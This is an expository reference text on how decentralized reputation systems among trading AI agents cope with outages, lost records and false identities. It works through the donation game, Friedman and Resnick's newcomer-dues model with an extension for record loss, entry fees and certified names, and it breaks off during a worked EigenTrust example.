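# Decentralized reputation among AI agents under partial outages and false identities

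## How participants enforce good conduct through reputation, and what can break it

Reputation enforcement deters bad conduct without a central authority that imposes penalties. Participants record how others behave and consult the records before they deal with a stranger. If someone's record is bad, they refuse to deal with them or treat them worse. Traders have relied on this since at least the Middle Ages. It now matters for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, because they have begun to buy services from one another, each on behalf of a principal (the person or organization it acts for). Reputation enforcement can break down when part of the infrastructure that holds the records fails, or when one actor operates under several names.

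Suppose a small publisher's purchasing agent needs a Polish contract translated into English by the evening, and an agent it has never dealt with offers to do the work for 40 dollars, paid in advance and nonrefundable. The buyer cannot inspect the seller's code and does not know who runs it, but it can look the seller up in a shared pool of reports from earlier customers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this check in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, and note that MIT's Project NANDA is already assembling a registry that would supply signals such as accuracy, timeliness and incident counts. If the buyer finds 600 good reports on this seller, it might decide to pay. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorizing payments between AI agents, warns that a buyer that turns a global score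 directly into a payment decision can put any amount of money at risk, because the score does not limit how much the buyer pays.

Five things must happen before such reports can keep a seller honest. A customer has to observe what the seller did, which for a translation may take someone who reads both languages. The customer then has to report it, and a machine has to store the report under the seller's name. The next buyer has to look up the report before paying, and then has to sanction a seller with a bad record by refusing to deal with it or offering it worse terms. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) repeats the standard definition of a reputation system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback on past behavior. That definition covers reporting, storage and lookup, and leaves observation and sanction to the participants.

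Different failures affect different steps. Fake reviews corrupt reporting. Deleting a database destroys the stored data, while a failed query server blocks lookup but leaves the data intact. If a seller changes its name, the first four steps still work, but the sanction falls on a name that nobody uses any more.

### The donation game

Biologists and economists study this kind of enforcement as indirect reciprocity. Direct reciprocity is an exchange of favors between the same two parties, whereas in indirect reciprocity "I help you and somebody else helps me" (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*). The standard model is the donation game, which *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes as the basis for experiments with language-model agents.

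In each round, agents are paired at random, and one agent in each pair is the donor. The donor can either cooperate, which costs it c and gives the recipient a larger benefit b, or defect, which gives both nothing. Donors and recipients then swap roles and find new partners, and no two agents meet twice. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. At γ = 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents today. The seller that already has the 40 dollars is in the donor's position, because doing the work costs it c and gives the buyer b.

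Suppose first that only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. Let V be the donor's expected total payoff from the next round onward. V is the same whether the donor cooperates or defects, because the donor never meets this recipient again and its future partners don't know what it did. Cooperating therefore yields −c + γV and defecting yields γV, so defecting is better by exactly c in every round, however large b is.

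That argument assumes that agents respond only to public information. If they don't, a cheated recipient could start defecting against everyone it meets, and its victims could do the same. In a small community, the defection might eventually reach the original cheat. Nowak and Sigmund discuss this strategy and explain that it is a poor one because it hurts the wrongdoer only after many rounds, punishes many innocent players first, and can be set off by a single mistake.

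Now let everyone see every action. Zhu and colleagues consider a severe rule under which all agents cooperate until someone publicly defects, and after that all defect forever. A donor that cooperates pays c now, receives b next round, pays c in the round after, and so on:

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor that defects gets 0 now and 0 from then on, so cooperating is at least as good when γ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. At γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 1.7/0.19, or about 8.9. At γ = 0.3, it is worth about −0.11, and the donor does better to cheat once and accept exclusion. The threat of exclusion deters an agent only if it expects to trade long enough to have something to lose, so it does not deter one that expects to shut down tomorrow.

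Zhu and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds without full visibility if recipients truthfully announce what their donors did. But in the proof, a recipient's own payoff does not depend on what it announces, so even a small bribe would make lying more profitable than honesty.

The condition γ ≥ c/b also does not guarantee cooperation. If all other donors defect whatever the records show, an agent that cooperates loses c and gets nothing in return. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium at every value of γ, even with perfect records and no outages. Good records make cooperation possible, but participants must also expect one another to act on them. A final round that everyone can foresee also prevents cooperation. No donor has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so none has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

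People respond to these incentives, at least in the laboratory. In the experiments that Nowak and Sigmund review, many players became more than twice as likely to donate once they knew later partners would learn of it. Some donated even when nobody would find out, which the model does not predict for purely selfish players.

A practical system also has to punish cheats and spare everyone else, including agents that refuse to help a cheat. A crude record would count those refusals against them. Nowak and Sigmund report an exhaustive calculation by Ohtsuki and Iwasa, who examined 4,096 strategies and found only eight that sustain cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies. All eight distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. To tell them apart, an observer needs the records of both the agent that refused and the agent that was refused, and possibly those of their earlier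 partners, so every judgment takes several successful lookups.

### One actor, several names

In the donation game, each name is assumed to belong permanently to one actor. On most open networks, however, a name is a cryptographic key, and anyone can generate another in a fraction of a second. Operating under several names, at once or in succession, is called identity splitting. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) mentions amplifying influence and evading punishment as reasons for doing it.

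Sybil identities are multiple names that a single actor presents as independent participants. For example, the translation seller might register three more agents that never translate anything and only post glowing reports about its original agent. Sybil identities attack the reporting step, where a reader treats the number of agents reporting as evidence.

In whitewashing, an actor abandons a name with a bad record and returns under a new one with no record. For example, a seller takes forty advance payments, delivers nothing, and returns the next morning as a newcomer. Reports about the old name, though accurate, are not linked to the new one.

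Pseudonym laundering means acquiring a name with a good record that someone else earned or fabricated, so that a bad actor looks established. A swindler might buy the key of a retired translation agent and use its 600 good reports to collect payments. A digital signature proves that the signer holds the key now, but not that the same party held it last year. Suspicion of newcomers restrains whitewashing but doesn't prevent laundering, because the acquired name already has a record. An actor can also combine these practices by using Sybil identities to fabricate the good record it later exploits.

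*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models whitewashing as a decision about capital. A good reputation attracts customers, who entrust money to the agent. At each point the agent can carry on honestly, or take a share of that money and restart from a penalized position. A better reputation increases both the future value of staying honest and the amount available to steal. The model also distinguishes the level of a reputation from its maturity, because an excellent average from three customers attracts less work than the same average from three thousand. The main drawback of taking a new name is therefore the time needed to rebuild a mature record, even where registration costs almost nothing. Honest newcomers face part of the same delay, since they also start with an empty record.

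A network might try to ensure that each actor holds only one name. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that this is practically impossible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. A participant that knows nothing about the machines behind two names can test whether they are separate only by setting a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But the weakest honest participant must also be able to pass the test, so an actor with 500 times that participant's computing power can pass 500 tests at once and hold 500 names. If the tests happen at different times, the number of names has no limit, because one machine can take the tests one after another.

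Letting established names vouch for new ones does not keep out false names. Suppose a new name needs ten vouchers. Ten dishonest participants can supply them for any number of false names, and so can fewer than ten if they have enough computing power to pass for ten. If 1,000 honest participants do not coordinate their tests, even one weak machine can present one name to the first ten, another to the next ten, and so on, until it has 100 names, each with ten vouchers from honest participants. Preventing these attacks would require participants to have nearly identical resources, everyone to test all names at the same moment, and the required number of vouchers to exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

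The result rules out guaranteed prevention, but it does not show that Sybil identities are easy to create. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines how much of a resource each additional identity takes when a network demands one. Observed numbers suggest that the amount can be small. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or close to 90 agents per person. Running that many agents becomes an attack when they pose as independent parties.

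### Unreadable, lost and divided records

In a partial outage, some of the machines, links or services that a reputation system needs stop working while the rest keep running. This affects the records in different ways, which call for different responses.

An outage can prevent a buyer from looking up a seller's record when it has to decide, even though the record still exists. If the server that answers queries about the translation seller stops responding at four in the afternoon, the 600 reports remain intact and will be available again by midnight, but the publisher needs its contract by the evening. Any payment the buyer makes before the server recovers may be final.

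Record loss is permanent. If a company deletes the only copy of a seller's history, an agent with 600 satisfied customers looks new and has to rebuild both the level and the maturity of its reputation. A cheat in the same database also looks new, because its bad record is gone. Software can also confuse an unreadable record with a lost one. A buyer's program that treats an unanswered query as "no reports found" will treat any seller whose record it can't read as a newcomer.

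When the network splits, lookups still succeed, without error messages or blank records, but they can give different answers about the same seller. Suppose the link between the European and American copies of the pool of reports fails, and both copies keep accepting reports and answering queries. If a seller then cheats a customer in Europe, European agents will refuse to deal with it, while American agents will still see a spotless history and keep paying it.

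The disagreement can spread from the cheat to those who punish it. If a European agent refuses to deal with the seller, an American observer sees it turning away a party in good standing. Under a rule that penalizes unjustified refusals, the European agent's own reputation then falls. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this dynamic among individuals who keep private opinions. Once they disagree about one member of the group, they also judge all its later dealings differently, and the disagreements multiply. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* also finds that success depends on agreement, because wrongful punishments can cascade into general defection when reputations are inaccurate or individuals disagree about them. Both papers model partial observation and human error, and neither simulates a broken network link.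 But a network split creates the situation they start from, in which groups have seen different events. Repair is probably easier if each side has kept the underlying reports, which a merged system can judge afresh, than if it has kept only its verdicts.

### When lookups fail and names are cheap

Models of missing information usually assume that participants keep the same identity. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, let donors and observers know a recipient's reputation only some of the time, and searched every combination of simple rules for acting and for judging. Cooperation required the chance of knowing a reputation to exceed c/b, which is one third in the example above. The acting rule that sustained cooperation was to help recipients whose reputation is good or unknown and refuse those whose reputation is bad. Players in the model keep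 one identity throughout. If they could change names, a cheat could become unknown at will and receive help under this rule.

This is the difficulty that joins the two threats. The table shows what the publisher's agent learns about a seller in each condition.

| Seller | Records readable | Records unreadable | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest veteran | Long good record | No answer | Empty record |
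| Honest newcomer | Empty record | No answer | Empty record |
| Cheat under its old name | Bad record | No answer | Empty record |
| Cheat under a fresh name | Empty record | No answer | Empty record |
| Cheat under a bought name | Long good record | No answer | Empty record |

When the records are available, the buyer can tell a veteran agent from a cheat that has just changed its name. During the outage it cannot. A lenient rule, which engineers call fail-open, admits veterans whose records are temporarily unavailable, but it also admits every new name. A strict rule, called fail-closed, shuts out both. The better choice depends on how often lookups fail and how much a bad deal costs.

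Some evidence may survive an outage, such as a registration date stored on a separate system. That date would expose a name created last night, but not one that a cheat bought, or registered a year ago and left idle. An outage also weakens the defenses against Sybil identities. Douceur's argument assumes an ideal network, where every message arrives within a bounded time, and even there the defense requires all participants to test all names at once, which is impossible when some are offline.

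Reid and colleagues write that without dependable identities, an agent can defect and then appear as a different agent in its next interaction. As of August 2026, they knew of no deployed reputation system with the identity infrastructure to prevent this.

### What "decentralized" can mean

Systems called "decentralized" differ widely in who stores the reports, who turns them into scores, and who punishes. On eBay, as Nowak and Sigmund described it, members rate each other after a sale and the accumulated ratings are public. The company stores and adds up the ratings, while buyers decide whom to avoid. Only the punishment is decentralized, and only partly, since a platform operator can also suspend an account.

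Other designs are more decentralized. According to Prost's comparison, PeerTrust keeps feedback in a distributed hash table, a lookup table split across participants' machines, and computes trust on demand from whatever feedback it retrieves. In MagMell, Prost's own proposal, a committee of validators puts all events into a single ordered log, from which any participant can recompute every reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a web of trust with no single score, where an agent has a portfolio of signed credentials issued by other agents for particular skills.

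The effect of an outage depends on where reputation records are stored. If one company stores them all, a single failure makes every record unavailable. In a distributed table, losing some machines may remove some of the reports, and someone checking a reputation may compute a score from the rest without noticing that any are missing. A buyer with its own copy of a log can keep working from slightly old information. An agent that carries its own credentials can show them while a registry is down, but it has no reason to show one that records a failure.

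A system can also distribute storage, scoring and punishment but still depend on a central body for its names. Douceur's example was CFS, a cooperative storage network that identified each machine partly by its internet address and so relied on ICANN, which coordinates the allocation of those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for the next version of the internet protocol would have removed much of that central allocation. CFS would then have lost much of its protection against Sybil identities, even if its own code stayed the same.

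## A model community in which anyone can change names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that when members can freely whitewash their reputations by changing names, a community can keep up most of its cooperation, but only by treating newcomers badly.

Their community has M members. Each period, chance sorts them into pairs, and the two members of a pair decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell shows what a member gets:

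| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Member cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Member defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns a member exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. The pair's combined payoff is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one defects and 0 if both defect. The community's value, meaning the average payoff per member per period, is therefore 1 minus the share of members who defect.

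At the end of each period, a share α of the members leave without knowing in advance that they would, and as many newcomers arrive. With α = 0.1, a member stays for ten periods on average. Everyone can read the full history of every name, but members can change names freely, and one who does looks exactly like a newcomer. With a small probability ε, a member does the opposite of what it intended, and with the same probability it accidentally loses its name and has to start again. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a backgammon player whose connection drops during a losing game, which the opponent may mistake for bad sportsmanship.

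### Whom to punish

The obvious convention punishes only the offender. Members cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the convention in the previous period, and defect for one period against anyone who did not. This works if names are fixed. A cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, when its partner defects, unless it has left by then. The expected loss of 2(1 − α) exceeds the gain as long as α is below one half. But if members can change names freely, the cheat can return under a new name, and its next partner will cooperate with it. Any member can do this every period.

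Friedman and Resnick next consider the grim trigger, the rule of permanent defection that Zhu and colleagues applied to the donation game. The punishment falls on the whole community, so a new name gives no protection. A member who cooperates can expect to collect 1 per period for the rest of its stay, or 1/α in total (10 at α = 0.1). A member who defects gets 2 and then nothing. Everyone cooperates, and the value is 1, until somebody makes a mistake. In a community of 1,000 whose members each make a mistake once in a thousand moves on average, the chance that a period passes without one is about 37 percent.

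Limiting the punishment to a few periods doesn't help, because with 10,000 members and the same error rate, about ten mistakes would occur every period and the community would never leave the punishment phase. Friedman and Resnick add that such a convention might attract malicious participants, since one of them could stop cooperation with a single move.

### Punishment without any records

Collective punishment can also work without names or records, so it is the natural fallback for a community whose records have all become unreadable. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them personally. The result relies on contagious punishment, in which victims of a defection defect against everyone they meet afterward. Nowak and Sigmund judged this strategy a poor one, and economists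 who tried to repair it ran into two difficulties.

A member who has just been cheated may be the only one who knows, and may do better to keep cooperating so that defection spreads more slowly. If victims reason this way, the threat of spreading defection is not credible. Kandori's solution required the loss from cooperating with a defector to be large, and implausibly large in a big community (Pei 2023, *Lecture 16*). *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison 1994) gives a better solution, in which a public random number decides each period whether to declare an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. Frequent amnesties soften the punishment until it is just strong enough to deter the first defection. Once defection is spreading, one more defector does less additional harm, so a member who has met a defector no longer gains by continuing to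 cooperate.

The other difficulty is error, because under Kandori's rule a single defection destroys all cooperation. Ellison showed that the version with amnesties survives a small amount of noise. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that this result holds if mistakes become rare in a community of fixed size, but not if the community grows while the number of mistakes per period stays the same.

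Wolitzky also reports a theorem, proved with Sugaya, about communities in which each member has some small, fixed probability of being someone who always defects. If such a community is anonymous and large enough, the average payoff falls almost to that of universal defection, however patient the other members are. A community with 50 members who always defect and one rational member who imitates them looks the same as a community with 51 who always defect. In a large population both are about equally likely, so the imitator's choice hardly changes how others behave toward it. Recognizing past partners doesn't help if any two members seldom meet. Members need information about nearly everyone, and the amount they need grows with the size of the community. Shared records supply this information, so a large network that loses access to its records can't count on contagious punishment to replace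 them.

### Why dues work

Friedman and Resnick's solution puts anyone who uses a new name at a disadvantage. Entrants are members whose names have no history, and veterans are members whose names have a clean history. Veterans cooperate with one another, and so do entrants. When a veteran meets an entrant, the entrant cooperates but the veteran defects with probability q. This treatment is the entrant's dues, and after one period of it the entrant becomes a veteran. A member whose name has a bad record does best to take a new name and go through the dues period again.

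To see how large q must be, take a large community in which mistakes are rare, and suppose that a veteran cheats. It gains 1 now. With probability 1 − α it is still there in the next period, as an entrant. It then meets a veteran with probability 1 − α, and if that veteran collects dues, the cheat gets −1 instead of the 1 it would have had, a loss of 2. With probability α it meets an entrant, and it loses 1, because it gets 1 from mutual cooperation where a veteran could have collected 2. The expected loss is

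(1 − α) · q · [2(1 − α) + α] = q(1 − α)(2 − α).

Members stay honest if this is at least 1, so the smallest sufficient q is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. At α = 0.1 that is about 0.58. An entrant's first period is then worth about −0.05 on average, and a veteran's period is worth about 1.06.

The only members who defect are veterans collecting dues. Their share of the community is (1 − α) · α · q, which simplifies to α/(2 − α), so the value is

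1 − α/(2 − α).

At α = 0.1 it is 0.947. Over an average stay of ten periods, each member loses about half a unit under the convention, a loss needed to make one period of good standing worth keeping.

Dues take many forms in practice. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who held back goods until a new buyer's check had cleared, and collectors of cards for the game *Magic* who expected the partner without a reputation to send cards first. They also describe an online support group for parents of premature babies that a girl had deceived for months. Members then agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were such parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers.

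*Identity changes and the efficiency of reputation systems* (Wibral, 2014) reports the same pattern in a laboratory experiment. In one of two experimental markets, sellers could erase their ratings and start over. Buyers there trusted sellers less, and sellers were less trustworthy. Buyers were especially wary of new sellers because they couldn't tell a genuine newcomer from a cheat who had started over. They still earned a positive return on what they entrusted to sellers, so letting sellers change identities weakened the reputation system without making it useless.

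### Why no convention does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that 1 − α/(2 − α) is the most that any convention can achieve in a large community with rare but recurring mistakes. They call this maximum the stable value. They let the population grow without limit at a fixed error rate, and only then let the error rate shrink to zero, so that every period contains some mistakes. Taking the limits in the opposite order would give a value of 1, because a grim trigger would never go off.

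In the proof, veterans must on average do better than entrants by enough to make a fresh start unattractive. A cheat gains 1 and loses this difference only if it remains in the community. When α = 0.1, it remains with probability 0.9, so the difference must be at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The most efficient way to create the difference is for veterans to defect against entrants. Each such defection lowers an entrant's payoff by 2 and raises a veteran's by 1, reducing the community's total payoff by only 1. If two entrants defect against each other, the total payoff falls and no veteran gains. Friedman and Resnick conclude that schemes in which newcomers start with small deals and work their way up are less efficient than schemes that pass value from newcomers to veterans.

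Charging dues only after a period in which someone misbehaved would not spare the innocent in a large community, because someone always misbehaves. Making the dues rise with the number of offenses in the previous period would deter a prospective cheat no better than a constant charge. One deliberate defection among hundreds of accidental ones barely changes the expected total, so the cheat can ignore its own effect on the next period's dues.

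### When records disappear

In Friedman and Resnick's limit, accidental losses of names approach zero, but a failing database could destroy many names. The calculation below is this reference's own extension of their model. It assumes a large community, ignores mistakes, and limits dues to one period.

Suppose that between one period and the next, a share λ of the remaining members' records vanishes, good and bad alike. A member's record is still in use in the next period only if the member has stayed and the record has survived, which happens with probability

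s = (1 − α)(1 − λ).

In any period, a share s of the members are recognizable veterans. The other 1 − s look new, but they include both newcomers and veterans whose records are gone.

A veteran that cheats gains 1 now, as before. Cheating makes a difference to its next period only if it stays and its record would otherwise have survived, because a veteran that loses its record pays dues anyway. That gives a probability of s. In that case it loses 2q if it meets a recognizable veteran, with probability s, and q if it meets someone who looks new, with probability 1 − s. The expected cost is

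s · q · [2s + (1 − s)] = s · q · (1 + s).

Since q cannot exceed 1, deterrence is possible only if s(1 + s) ≥ 1, which requires s to be at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Above that point the community sets q at 1/[s(1 + s)]. The share of members who defect is s(1 − s)q, or (1 − s)/(1 + s), and the value is 2s/(1 + s). With no record loss, s equals 1 − α and the formula gives Friedman and Resnick's result again. For α = 0.1:

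| Records lost per period (λ) | Survival probability (s) | Members who look new | Dues probability (q) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.947 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 19% | 0.68 | 0.895 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 28% | 0.81 | 0.837 |
| 0.31 (breaking point) | 0.618 | 38% | 1.00 | 0.764 |

When records are lost, more members look new and have to pay dues, and the dues have to be harsher because a clean record is worth less if it may vanish. At λ = 0.2, almost two thirds of those who pay dues are veterans who have paid before. Just past the breaking point, even making dues certain no longer deters cheating, and the value drops from 0.764 to 0 unless the community finds another convention. A network could therefore lose records at a growing rate for a long time with only a mild decline before cooperation fails.

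λ measures the loss between one deal and the next, so a loss of 31 percent is enormous if a period is an hour but small if it is a year. Agents that trade every few minutes could tolerate a very unreliable archive. For agents that trade twice a year, ordinary company closures might cause losses close to the threshold.

The same arithmetic applies when records are unreadable for one period and then return, as long as everyone treats their owners as entrants in the meantime and the owners know this. It does not apply to a one-time loss of every record. If that happened without warning, everybody would look new, entrants would cooperate with one another as usual, and the loss would do no harm. An announced deletion would be much worse, because members who know that today's conduct will be erased from the record have no reason to behave well today.

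Record losses that members choose are more harmful than random ones. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a member can keep its whole history or discard all of it. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) lets players erase individual reports, as a restaurant does when it bribes a customer to take down a bad review. A player can then cheat and erase the evidence, so its prospects never get worse. Once it has the best record worth having, it has no reason to cooperate. Pei proves that players who live long enough almost never cooperate. In games where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever its partner does, as in the table above, players never cooperate, however long they live, in equilibria that are robust to small private differences in payoffs. An agent that selects which credentials to show is in much the same position.

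### Would longer dues help?

Lengthening dues to counter record loss makes a fresh start less attractive to a veteran, but it also weakens entrants' incentive to behave, which Friedman and Resnick's proof also requires. Suppose a name needs two clean periods to count as established. An entrant in its first period will then pay dues in the next one whether it cheats or not. Good conduct brings a reward only in the period after that, and only if the record survives twice, which has probability s². The share of established members is also s². Repeating the calculation with s² in place of s gives the condition s²(1 + s²) ≥ 1, or s ≥ 0.786. At α = 0.1, the entrants' incentive fails at λ = 0.13 instead of 0.31.

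Heavy dues in the first period and lighter ones in the second would avoid this setback but wouldn't improve on one-period dues. An entrant that behaves stays one step ahead of an otherwise identical entrant that cheated, until its record disappears. The total advantage of that step over all future periods equals the average payoff of members with records minus the payoff of entrants, however treatment varies with a record's age. If entrants cooperate with one another, this difference can't exceed 1 + s, a limit that one-period dues already reach.

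Harsher dues deter cheating over a wider range. If entrants must defect against one another as well, a cheat's expected loss rises to 2s, and deterrence works for s as low as 0.5, or λ = 0.44. But at that point half of all members defect in any period, and the value has fallen to 0.5. The limit of 0.618 therefore applies only to a community that lets newcomers cooperate with one another.

### Entry fees

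A community could charge money for each name and treat newcomers well. With a fee F, a cheat that has to buy a new name loses F if it is still in the community, so F must be at least 1/(1 − α) to deter cheating, or 1.11 at α = 0.1. The fee itself destroys no value because it only moves money from one party to another. Friedman and Resnick consider sharing the proceeds among existing members, so that each gets back on average what it paid. But that would tempt members to stay just to collect their share, and someone who expects to stay only briefly would never recover the fee.

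If the operator keeps the money, differences in wealth become a problem. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money matters a hundred times as much to poor members as to wealthy ones. At α = 0.1, membership in a fully cooperative community is worth 10 over an average stay, so the poor will pay at most 10. A fee of F matters to a wealthy member as much as 0.01F does to a poor one. F must be at least 111 to outweigh a gain of 1 from cheating, since the member has a 90 percent chance of still being there to pay. A fee high enough to deter the wealthy therefore keeps out the poor, and if the poor can afford the fee, the wealthy can cheat in every period and buy a new name each time.

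Fees work better than dues when records are lost. In the extension above, a fee deters cheating if s · F ≥ 1, and unlike q, F has no upper limit. At λ = 0.2, a fee of 1.39 is enough. If the failure destroys only reports, honest members pay nothing extra. If it also destroys registrations, they have to buy new ones, which at λ = 0.2 would take about a quarter of what they earn.

*Endogenous Reputation Formation* (Kamei, 2015) reports a laboratory test of a small fee for hiding one's identity. Subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, for 20 periods on average, and chose before each encounter whether to show or hide an identification number. When hiding was free, many hid and cooperation broke down. With the fee, almost everyone showed their number, and cooperation was statistically similar to that in groups whose members had no choice. The result supports the basic mechanism,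 but the conditions were easy. Each player had a one-in-three chance of meeting the same partner again in the next period, and everyone faced the same fee in the same currency.

A deposit that a cheat forfeits might spread the burden more fairly than a fee, because it can grow with the business an agent handles. Gatta and colleagues add such a deposit to their model and find that it is costly for honest agents, who must lock up capital they could have used elsewhere. If that capital is expensive enough, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat for agents that handle a lot of business, although within the range they study it never turns an honest agent into a cheat. A deposit also requires someone to decide when an agent has forfeited it, and Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because many people on the internet distrust such a central authority.

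### Names that can't be replaced

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one for a given arena, such as a marketplace or a group of forums. Members defect against anyone who uses an ordinary name. With certified names, they follow the simple convention of punishing only offenders. Since a cheat can't get a second certificate, the stable value rises to 1. Newcomers pay no dues, and the scheme excludes nobody for lack of money.

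The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, using the analogy of an envelope and carbon paper. An applicant puts a letter stating her new name and a sheet of carbon paper into an envelope, signs the outside with her real name, and sends it to the intermediary. The intermediary checks her signature, confirms that she has not applied before, and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper transfers the intermediary's signature to the letter. The applicant then has a signed letter certifying a name that the intermediary has never seen.

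In the electronic version, the name is a public key, and the applicant holds the matching private key. Before sending the public key to the intermediary, she multiplies it by a random number, which hides it as the envelope did. The intermediary signs the result, and she then removes the random factor, leaving a valid signature on the original key. Anyone can check the certificate, but the intermediary can't connect it to her unless she starts using it so soon that the timing reveals the connection. She can avoid this by waiting for a random interval before using it.

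Certified names also withstand the loss of records better than dues do. A cheat escapes only if its bad record disappears, so its expected loss is 2s. Deterrence therefore holds down to s = 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 0.44 at α = 0.1. Honest members whose records disappear lose nothing, because the community trusts newcomers. If nobody makes mistakes, the value stays at 1 up to λ = 0.44, whereas with dues it has already fallen to 0.764 at λ = 0.31.

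The intermediary allows each member only one certificate. This stops cheats from returning, but it would also shut out an honest member who loses their name because their private key is destroyed. The intermediary can't cancel the old certificate and issue another, because the blinding prevents it from knowing which one to cancel.

The scheme also reintroduces a central point of control, since competing intermediaries would have to share lists of who already has a certificate. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the monopoly and auditing the winner. They concede that a person could use other people's identities to collect several certificates, but expect most people to be reluctant to lend theirs. In a wider arena, a cheat's bad record is visible in more places, but it is also easier to link activities that a person wants to keep apart, such as selling children's toys and selling sex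 toys. Software agents have no civil identity, so the certificate would have to belong to the principal.

### What the model leaves out

The public history in the model is always accurate. Friedman and Resnick set aside whether participants report truthfully, but they note that eBay users hesitated to leave negative feedback for fear of getting some in return. Inaccurate reporting would weaken deterrence. Unfair complaints, which Prost lists as a separate form of attack, would make honest veterans pay dues again, and missing complaints would let cheats keep their names.

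Sybil identities are a greater threat to the dues. A member of the model community uses one name at a time and can't choose its partners, so it can become a veteran only by cooperating with a stranger who may take advantage of it. On an open network, an actor could register two names and have them record a successful deal with each other. Both would look like veterans, though neither had cooperated with a stranger. If staging such deals takes no money or effort, starting over carries no penalty, and q has no effect at any level. An actor can also avoid the dues by buying a veteran's name, at whatever price it sells for.

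In the model, a veteran of fifty periods can gain exactly as much by cheating as an entrant can, whereas real customers entrust more to a seller with a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues show that a better record can therefore weaken the incentive to stay honest. In their numerical example, an agent earns a fee of 6 percent on the business it handles and could steal 70 percent of it. If it values next period's income at 90 percent of today's, the fees from staying honest forever are worth 60 percent of one period's business, less than it could steal at once. When reputations change slowly, every improvement in such an agent's record makes cheating more tempting. If it instead values next period's income at 95 percent of today's, the fees are worth 120 percent, and a better record strengthens the incentive to stay honest. Dues that deter a seller of 40-dollar translations from cheating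 may therefore fail to deter the same seller once customers trust it with 40,000 dollars.

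## EigenTrust and one shared score for every peer in a file-sharing network

Friedman and Resnick's model assumes an accurate public history of every name. File-sharing networks of the early 2000s had no such history. Their members, called peers, were computers that downloaded files directly from one another under names that revealed little about their owners. Some malicious peers answered almost any search with a decoy, a file that someone had tampered with or that did not work. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* to identify the peers that supply decoys rather than the decoys themselves, since one peer can produce unlimited decoys. EigenTrust combines the experiences of all peers into a single score for each peer, and peers use these scores to choose where to download from.

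### How the algorithm calculates a score

Each peer i starts from its own downloads. For every other peer j, it subtracts the number of unsatisfactory downloads from the number of satisfactory ones and gets s_ij. It then replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total, so that its trust in all other peers adds up to 1:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Dividing by the total stops a peer from gaining influence by reporting enormous numbers. It also loses information, because a peer that cheated i gets the same zero as a peer that i has never met. Once everyone rates a cheat at zero, it gains nothing by whitewashing, but the network cannot treat it worse than a newcomer.

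EigenTrust then combines these opinions, giving more weight to those of peers that others trust. Every peer begins with the same score. In each round, a peer divides its current score among the others in proportion to its trust in them, and its new score is the sum of what it receives. If C is the table of all the c_ij and t is the list of scores, one round replaces t with Cᵀt. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

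Kamvar and colleagues then add pre-trusted peers, such as the machines of the network's designers. A list p divides a total weight of 1 among them and gives everyone else 0. A constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the total score goes to them directly in each round. The final scores satisfy

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

A peer's EigenTrust score is the share of time that an imaginary traveler moving through the network would spend at that peer. At each step, the traveler jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability a, and otherwise chooses the next peer according to how much the current peer trusts each one. PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages, works in much the same way.

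### Four peers and a ring of Sybil identities

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cal and Mal each run one peer. Ana splits her trust equally between Ben and Cal, Ben splits his between Ana and Cal, and Mal splits his between Ana and Ben. Cal has had four good downloads from Ana, four from Ben and two from Mal, so he gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 of his trust.

Each peer starts with a score of 0.25. In the first round, Ana receives half of Ben's score, 40% of Cal's and half of Mal's, which makes 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.35. Ben also gets 0.35, Cal gets 0.25, and Mal gets 0.05. After more rounds, the three honest peers settle at 0.313 each and Mal at 0.063.

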